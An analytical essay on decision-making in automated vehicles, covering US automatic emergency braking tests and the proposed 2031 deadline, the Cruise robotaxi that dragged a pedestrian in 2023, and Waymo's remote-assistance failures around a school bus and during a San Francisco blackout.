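In the tests above 80 km/h, the driver also presses the brake about one second after the warning, so the tests do not require cars to stop themselves from 100 km/h (62 mph), although critics often say they do. The driver's braking makes the system's decision easier because it is good evidence that the hazard is real. The decision is harder at 80 km/h with no help from the driver, when the system has to brake before it can rule out a late swerve. AEB must also operate at up to 145 km/h, although NHTSA does not test it at that speed.

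For pedestrians, AEB must work at up to 73 km/h. The tests use adult mannequins that cross from either side, stand in the car's path or walk along it, and a child mannequin that runs out from behind parked cars. NHTSA repeats some of the adult tests in the dark, at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car must pass these with dipped headlights and again with full beams. Testing in the dark matters because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen then.

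Drivers will not normally be able to switch the system off, with narrow exceptions such as towing, some off-road driving and police vehicles. One reason NHTSA gave for not leaving pedestrian braking to the market is that it protects people outside the car. Bonnefon and colleagues likewise found a gap in their surveys between the cars people approved of and the ones they wanted to buy.

### Two tests for false alarms

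FMVSS 127 has two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a poor system may mistake the plate for an obstacle. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars.

The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking, about 2.5 m/s², to whatever the driver is doing. A car that braked at just under this limit for one second would lose almost 9 km/h and still pass. A false warning does not count as a failure.

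A pass on the track, where each run lasts a few seconds, shows that the system can handle two known sources of confusion, but it provides very little evidence about daily traffic. If a car braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles, a typical driver would experience this about once in eight years. But Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so a national fleet of such cars would make about 30 million needless stops a year. To show with 95% confidence that a car did better than once in 100,000 miles, testers would have to drive it about 300,000 miles without a needless stop.

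The tests also take place on dry, even pavement in clear weather, with no bridge or sign overhead and no objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path except those the test requires. These conditions make the results repeatable but exclude the overpasses and guardrails that truckers complain about. When NHTSA proposed the two tests in 2023, it described them as a baseline, not a comprehensive check.

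The imbalance gives carmakers an incentive to set the braking threshold too low. A more sensitive system is more likely to pass every collision test, across a wide range of speeds, and risks failing only the two false-alarm tests. But carmakers have other reasons to avoid phantom braking, including angry customers and possible recalls. Before issuing the rule, NHTSA considered replacing the two tests with documents about a carmaker's design process or a requirement that cars store data. Stored data would have been useful alongside the tests, because it could show how often cars brake on real roads and what their sensors registered each time.

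### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032 instead of 2030. The 2029 deadline is still the law, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment. Some outlets have reported the change as final, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. The title of NHTSA's own press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, gives the same impression.

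NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The press release gives no pass rates. The agency fears that carmakers will be unable to certify some vehicles in time and so will not be allowed to sell them. In 2024, by contrast, NHTSA said that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both the test car and the mannequin, even at speeds above those in its existing tests.

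The industry had drawn a different conclusion from the agency's results. John Bozzella, head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, pointed out that only one vehicle had met all the proposed requirements, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Automaker Group Urges Congress to Backpedal on Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. Both accounts can be true, since a car can do well in many tests and still fail the standard.

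The carmakers' main concern is false alarms. The Alliance argues that stopping from higher speeds means braking earlier, which would surprise drivers and lead to rear-end collisions, according to The Truth About Cars' *Auto Industry Group Pushes Back Against the NHTSA's Updated AEB Rules*. Bozzella predicted that cars would become "unpredictable, erratic". The Alliance prefers the European standard, which requires cars to avoid a collision only at lower speeds and accepts a slower impact at higher ones. NHTSA rejected most of the industry's objections in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance sued in early 2025, and the case is still pending, according to a Reuters story in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

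The carmakers are right up to a point, because braking earlier does mean acting on weaker evidence. How much harm this would do depends on how often the cars would brake needlessly and how often another vehicle would be close behind. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and its risks, two and a half years after it issued the rule. Bozzella's prediction may be right, but without such data it is not a sufficient reason to weaken the standard.

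Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since carmakers already had more than five years and about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because a car's AEB can meet the 2016 promise and still fall far short of the standard. The group also finds it odd that the government would delay the AEB rule while speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

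NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It estimated a cost of $354 million a year and a net benefit of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. If no car met the standard before it had to, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths and 49,000 more injuries. The actual numbers should be lower, because carmakers are improving their systems anyway. IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and lorries as targets, and says manufacturers have responded to it.

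NHTSA's evidence also doesn't justify delaying the whole standard. The 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light, which is a reason to allow more time for those tests but not for the slower ones in daylight. NHTSA's 2023 proposal staggered its deadlines, with some of the pedestrian requirements taking effect a year after the rest. With a similar timetable now, the agency could enforce the easier tests from 2029 and collect data on false braking before enforcing the harder ones. Pedestrians would still wait longest for protection at night, when most of their deaths occur.

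## Cruise's decision to move after a collision

After a driverless car hits something and stops, it must either stay where it is or move out of traffic, with no driver to get out and look underneath. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later to find a better place to park, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

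Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the taxi's data. Cruise (2024) filed the review with California's utilities commission after blacking out large parts of it.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | The pedestrian, who has crossed the taxi's lane against the signal, pauses in the next lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her without braking | 17.6 mph |
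| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi sets off again | Reaches 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

The driver of the Nissan fled. The police put most of the blame on that driver, though they also cited the pedestrian for crossing against the signal.

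### How the impact selected the response

Cruise's software graded each collision by how likely it was to have injured someone. The grade depended partly on whether the taxi had hit a motor vehicle or something smaller, and whether the impact was to the taxi's front, rear or side. The software treated every smaller object as a person, even one it could not identify. A frontal impact with a person triggered an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe, and the taxi would pull over in the outermost lane.

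The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to work out where the impact had occurred. At that point, most of her body was hidden from the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the taxi and chose to pull over.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no other place to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software searched for another spot. The taxi could have kept driving for up to 100 feet.

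According to Exponent, the root cause was that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. This diagnosis assumes that Cruise's rule for moving after a side impact was sound, which is doubtful. Someone knocked down beside a car may be lying in front of its rear wheels, so even a real side impact with a person is a poor reason to move. Cruise graded collisions by the estimated harm already done, but the danger of moving depends on where the person is now.

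Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the Cruise taxi's decision to move after the collision. Its software lost its classification of the pedestrian just before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the taxi did next, because the software treated any unidentified object as a person. Uber's software, by contrast, failed partly because it kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

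### What a "minimal risk condition" promises

Cruise's taxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this state need not be minimal, and that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. The definition covers the risk of another crash but not other dangers, such as a person under the car. It also describes where the car should end up but doesn't ensure that getting there is safe. The taxi was already stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, and then moved again to find a better position.

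Pulling over is still a sensible default after many collisions. A car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block a bus or fire engine. Stranded Cruise taxis had already clogged streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the lane quickly.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) notes that regulations require a car to reach a minimal risk condition when it can no longer handle the driving, but lack details on how to end the resulting standstill. A human operator has to understand the situation and judge whether it is more acceptable for the car to stay or to move.

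### The evidence under the car

The taxi's sensors recorded several signs of the pedestrian after the impact. The left front wheel ran over her after 0.23 seconds and triggered the anti-lock brakes. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control came on because her body was resisting the taxi's movement.

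The taxi finally stopped because its software detected a difference in speed between its wheels. The software attributed this to a broken wheel-speed sensor, according to a passage of the investigation quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), but one wheel was actually spinning on the pedestrian's leg. An earlier misdiagnosis had set the taxi moving, and this one may have kept it from dragging her another 80 feet. The taxi began to stop 5.8 seconds after the impact and took another three seconds to do so.

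Some of these signs are ambiguous on their own, since a wheel can also slip on a wet road. But the software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, lost her within a few feet of the taxi, and then registered a collision with a presumed person. After that, the software should have treated a slipping wheel as strong evidence that she was underneath, but according to Koopman, the taxi behaved as though it had forgotten her.

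### Why remote staff could not stop it

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could advise its driverless taxis. According to Koopman's reconstruction, they had video and sound from the taxi within five seconds of the impact, apparently with a slight delay. By then the taxi could have been moving for about three seconds. One operator later recalled hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the taxi was already pulling over. Luu's notes on the investigation include a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer said that the taxi had moved before the staff connected.

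Whichever account is right, the operators had almost no time to intervene. Someone who connected at five seconds would have had less than a second to understand the scene and act before the wheel fault stopped the taxi. Cruise had set up the link for situations like this one but had not made the taxi wait for an answer. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging.

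### Was the first impact unavoidable?

Cruise said publicly that its taxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. The consultants' findings partly support this. They estimated that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from the taxi's speed. They concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if the software had commanded braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The command came 0.53 seconds later, and the taxi slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. Cruise told regulators that the taxi had "braked aggressively", but according to Koopman the hard braking came only after the impact. Exponent accepts that braking somewhat earlier could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by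 how much.

No computer reacts instantly, so software that reacted only once she landed could not have avoided her altogether. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. If the software had treated that collision as a hazard and braked hard within about 2.1 seconds, the taxi would have stopped in time. Exponent says the impact might not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. On the same figures, a human driver who noticed the first collision and responded in 2 seconds could have stopped just short of her. Most drivers would have been slower, and some would not have noticed. A typical driver would therefore probably have hit her, but "unavoidably" is too strong for a taxi whose makers could have programmed it to brake when someone was hit in the next lane.

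Koopman also objects to how the taxi drove before either collision. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must reduce speed. It is debatable whether the taxi broke the rule, which also lets drivers take other action to keep the pedestrian safe, and the prediction was correct. It is clearer that accelerating left the taxi less time to react, since a slower taxi would have been further away when she fell. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her. The software checked whether either path would cross the taxi's, but not what would happen if they crossed each other.

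More broadly, Koopman objects that the technical review keeps changing its standard. It treats the taxi as a highly capable machine when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, as an immature one when it loses track of her, and as an ordinary human when it brakes late. The two main standards also lead to opposite verdicts on the dragging. The taxi did what Cruise had built it to do, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But it failed badly by the standard of a human driver. According to Exponent, an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The human standard is more useful here, because a system can follow its design perfectly and still do something that almost any driver would know not to do.

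### The recall and later cases

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was after the 2 October collision. The report does not describe the new rule, so it is unclear whether an updated taxi would stay where it was after any collision with a person or only after one very similar to the one on 2 October.

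The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the taxis off the road until they had fixed the fault. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case", and the company kept the taxis running. Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that the fault could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions would be rare in a fleet of a few hundred taxis, but if every car in America had the same fault, there would be 30,000 to 300,000 a year.

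The way Cruise reported the crash did the company more damage than the crash itself. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left the dragging out, as the Products Liability Law Reporter notes. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, Vogt left, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, calls Cruise's conduct towards the public outrageous, but also objects to the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because it leaves out the human driver who hit her first and fled.

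A similar problem appeared at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move but did not touch the rider again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that a stopped or barely moving Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying right next to it. According to heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the company said its update would improve tracking and further prevent the taxi from moving when a vulnerable person is near. This makes movement depend on where the person is, which Cruise's grades did not do directly.

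After a Waymo taxi hit a girl in Santa Monica in 2026, it stopped in its lane and a remote agent called the emergency services, according to the NTSB. After the Cruise collision in San Francisco, a bystander called them, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had.

### A threshold for moving off

Pulling over is an action, so the threshold formula applies to it, even though engineers tend to think of a fallback as what happens when a machine stops acting. Suppose that driving off with a person under the car does 99 units of harm, and that staying in the lane when nobody is under the car does 1, through delays and the risk of a crash from behind. The car should then move only if it is more than 99/(99 + 1), or 99%, sure that nobody is under it.

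The threshold for moving depends on the road. On a motorway, where a lorry might hit the stationary car at full speed, staying might do 20 units of harm, which would lower the threshold to 99/119, or about 83%. A single fallback rule will therefore be wrong on some roads. Moving also shifts risk from the passengers and the drivers behind to anyone on the ground.

Staying and moving also require different evidence. The possibility that the car hit someone is enough to justify staying, but moving requires evidence that the space around and beneath the car is clear. A sensor that detects nothing provides that evidence only if it would have detected a person there. Suppose that half of the people a car hits end up underneath it, and that its sensors miss 80% of those people but never report one who isn't there. If the sensors detect nothing, the probability that someone is underneath is still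 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. For that probability to fall to 1%, the sensors could miss only about 1% of the people underneath. A car that cannot see under itself will rarely meet that standard without help, so after hitting a person it should normally wait until someone has looked.

Waiting can also do harm. The car may be on fire or standing on a railway line, and some robots have no safe way to stop because they fall over when they lose power. Rescuers may still want a car kept still when it has stopped on top of the person it hit, although that seems the strongest case for moving at once. Cruise's taxi came to rest with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs, and the rescuers asked Cruise to keep it still while they freed her.

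## Waymo cars that ask a person before proceeding

Unlike Cruise's taxi, the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sometimes wait for a person's answer before proceeding. In what the industry calls remote assistance, someone elsewhere gives the car information or advice, and the car does the driving. With a collision warning, by contrast, the machine warns and a person acts.

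The earlier rule for when a machine should ask assumed that the helper is always right and available. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for help at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars blocked streets. In Austin three weeks later, a helper gave a wrong answer and a Waymo car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

### What the person sees and does

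According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car sends a request when its software finds a situation ambiguous, and sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with unusually arranged cones, where the car may ask which lane is closed. The agent who takes the request sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. Usually the agent just answers a question. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or can propose a path for it to follow.

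The automated driving system stays in control throughout and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the system resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Each agent answers a request, typically within seconds, and then takes the next from whichever car needs help, rather than watching over particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

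*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says that requests per mile have fallen. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman disputes that a car is really in autonomous mode while it is asking for help. How the car handles a wrong or late answer matters more for safety.

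### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

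Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on its right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer, which came in daylight and clear weather. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, but Waymo's median one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and a bus loading children stays stopped for much longer.

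Markey's office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified when a car asks a factual question. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way, but a factual answer is much harder to check because the car asked only after its sensors had left the matter unclear.

Even so, the car had its own evidence, and one "No" should rarely have outweighed it. Suppose the software put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly reply "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly reply "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" replies, or about 16%, are wrong.

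If passing a bus with active signals is a loss of 99 and waiting needlessly is a loss of 1, the car should wait unless the probability that the signals are active is below 1%. If the software starts at 90%, a "No" from an agent would bring the probability below 1% only if agents were wrong less than about once in 900 questions. Even if the software started at 50%, a "No" from an agent who is right 98% of the time would leave a 2% chance that the signals were active, which is still above the threshold.

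A second "No" from another agent would be enough in both cases if the two agents' errors were independent, but they might not be, because both agents would be looking at the same video. Waiting is a better check, since the bus will eventually fold its stop arms and drive away.

### When a fallible helper is worth asking

The ask rule can include the helper's mistakes. Let e be the probability of a wrong answer, and suppose the car does whatever the agent says. Here a false alarm (F) is waiting for a bus whose signals are off, and a miss (M) is passing one whose signals are on. If p is the probability that the signals are on and A is the loss from the delay, the expected loss from asking is

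**A + e × [p × M + (1 − p) × F].**

The table uses the earlier values of A = 0.1, F = 1 and M = 99.

| Probability that signals are on | Wait without asking | Ask, agent always right | Ask, agent wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.88 |

If the car would already do the right thing in 9% of cases, asking is still much better than waiting, and it remains better until agents are wrong about 8% of the time. At 90%, asking is about 19 times worse than waiting, because the agent has few chances to help and many to cause a serious mistake.

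A car could avoid this by combining the reply with its own evidence and moving only when the probability of active signals fell below 1%. But if the car was already 90% sure the signals were active, a "No" from an agent who is right 98% of the time would never make it move, so there would be no reason to ask. A "No" also requires a more reliable agent than a "Yes, stay" does. The car can safely obey "Yes, stay" from a mediocre agent, because a mistake would only cause a delay.

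### Too many questions in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a human agent to confirm that it should proceed and waits for the reply. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

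Waymo (2026) described the failure in a filing to California's utilities commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the total may include stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it may overstate the number of cars waiting for an answer at a dark signal. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had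 moved by hand. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that stalled Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages, but they can fail in a larger one. In a hypothetical case, 800 cars are in the blackout area, each reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving, and 20 agents are free to help. Each agent takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute.

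| Share of dark signals at which cars ask | Cars waiting at any moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 20% | 16 | About 30 seconds |
| 30% | 133 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 40% | 300 | 7 minutes 30 seconds |

The agents keep up until the cars ask at about a quarter of the signals. Above that, questions arrive faster than the agents can answer them, and the queue grows until so many cars are stuck waiting that the rest send only 40 questions a minute. Raising the share of signals at which cars ask from 20% to 30% makes the average wait more than six times as long.

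These delays change whether a car should ask. If a 30-second wait counts as a loss of 0.1 and the loss grows in proportion to the time, a wait of 3 minutes 20 seconds counts as 0.67 and one of 7 minutes 30 seconds as 1.5. Under the earlier ask rule, asking is never worthwhile once the loss reaches 0.99. A car with the same view of a dark signal should therefore ask on a quiet day but not in a blackout.

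A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it, and its question delays the questions that come after it. A car that counts only its own delay will ask too often, so designers need to make the threshold for asking depend on the length of the queue of questions.

Staffing for the average day would not solve the problem, because one event can make many cars request help. On a normal day, a car that needs help with cones and one that needs help with a fire engine are unlikely to call at the same moment. But a power failure makes hundreds of cars call at once, mostly about the same thing. One person who knows that the power is out can therefore answer most of the questions together. Waymo now marks a blackout area for its cars, which reduces the number of requests, and has added an internal alert for sudden surges. However, if cars relied too heavily on the marked area, making it too wide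 could lead many of them to treat working signals as dark.

Bryant Walker Smith suspected a queueing failure before Waymo published its explanation. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so that some had to move before others could, which is hard to arrange if the system handles each car separately. Smith has said that a car arguably should not count as Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Level 4 is the industry's label for a car that never needs a person to take over within its set conditions.

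Other companies describe different fallbacks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This limits the harm from each unanswered question, but it would be harder to do in a blackout, because pulling over is more difficult on a gridlocked city street than on a freeway. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of taxis in service. Having fewer taxis on the road limits the number of questions.

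### The school bus recall and what followed

The January incident in Austin was one of many. By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the school year began in August. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in one case, the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools had reported six more cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025).

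Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

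That explanation does not cover every case. At least one of the Atlanta incidents came before the August release. The car in Austin on 12 January already had the fix, and moved after an agent gave it a wrong answer. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

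Both statements can be true. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The period after the fix is also much longer, and Waymo's cars were driving more. They drove about 2 million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) opened its first investigation, and over 4 million by February 2026. If, for example, there were 25 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 26 in the 36 school weeks after it, and weekly mileage doubled, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 80%. That would be a large improvement, although the fix was supposed to stop the behaviour.

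The lack of citations since March is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car usually gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and has not determined a probable cause. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

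### Whether the cars should have kept running

In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, when school buses are on the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives these hours. Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told ABC News that the cars should stay off the roads until the company fixed the problem.

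Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. In its letter to Markey, the company reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. According to NPR, Waymo also reported in late 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and independent analyses support its claim to be safer than human drivers.

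The record is strong evidence about injuries in general but much weaker evidence about a particular fault. It averages across many software versions, and the August 2025 release shows that an update can introduce a new error after a hundred million miles of good driving. Koopman similarly argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault was new, different software drove the earlier miles.

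Waymo also stresses that no car hit anyone in the school bus incidents, but there were too few incidents to show how dangerous the passes were. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended in a collision, 25 passes would produce no collision about 97.5% of the time. That collision rate would be alarming. American drivers illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times a year, according to a 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet, so the same rate would mean about 39,000 collisions a year.

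Waymo says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. The choice of baseline can produce either result. The survey's figure works out to about 13 illegal passes per million miles when spread over all the miles Americans drive in a year. The 25 known Waymo cases work out to about one per million, based on roughly 26 million miles driven in autumn 2025. But the survey's figure is an estimate of all illegal passes in the country, while the 25 cases come from only two school districts, and Waymo was also driving in several other cities.

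Austin allows a fairer comparison, because cameras on its school buses record both human drivers and Waymo cars. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that human drivers there used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. That is about 3,300 in a third of a school year, roughly the period in which Waymo's cars committed 19. For the two violation rates to be equal, about one in 175 of the vehicles that met the district's buses would have had to be a Waymo. The real share was probably smaller, since Waymo's national fleet of about 3,000 cars was spread over several cities. Koopman is more likely to be right about that autumn, though his multiple of ten is only a guess.

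Still, pausing the service for eight hours a day could also hurt people, if passengers switched to more dangerous cars. Suppose, using invented figures, that Waymo's Austin fleet drives 60,000 miles a week in those hours, that human drivers on the same trips would have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that Waymo's cars have 80% fewer. Waymo would then prevent about one injury crash every five weeks. The 19 known violations happened at a rate of about 1.5 a week, so a pause would reduce the number of injury crashes only if more than about one illegal pass in eight injured someone. If hitting a child is 100 times as bad as an average injury crash, many of which are minor, that threshold falls to about one in 800, which is far above any plausible rate.

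Waymo has a good argument against the full pause, at least if only expected harm counts. But that argument doesn't justify leaving the fault in place, because Waymo could have protected the children in less disruptive ways. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from buses. Waymo could also have made its cars stay put until the stop arms folded, whatever an agent said. That would have delayed a few passengers and drivers but kept all of the benefit shown in Waymo's injury record.

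Koopman also objects to Waymo judging its own fix, which it wrongly declared sufficient. He wants criteria for standing down that involve people outside the company. He points out that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and proposes something like a points system for driverless cars. Waymo's fleet drove as far in a week as a typical American does in about 150 years, so a fair points system would have to count violations per bus encountered. But his basic argument holds, because every car runs much the same software and a fault in one is likely to be present in the others.

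In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its taxis had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, as it had said about the school buses. This time, however, a regulator stopped the cars on the roads where the fault occurred without waiting for an injury. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country while it worked on a fix.

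## Force and distance limits for robots near people

Waymo's cars had to make the right decision about the school bus because a car that drives past one can kill a child. Designers of factory robots can often rely less on the machine's judgement by limiting how hard it can press or hit, or by keeping it far enough from people to stop in time, so that a wrong decision does little harm.

Here, a miss means that a robot arm keeps moving when a person is in its way. With the earlier harms of 99 for a miss and 1 for a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1% chance that a person is in the way. If a cap on force cuts the harm of a miss to 1, the threshold rises to 50%. The cap also makes poor calibration less harmful. If the software estimates the chance at almost zero when it is really 20%, and the arm keeps moving, the expected harm is 19.8 units without the cap and 0.2 with it.

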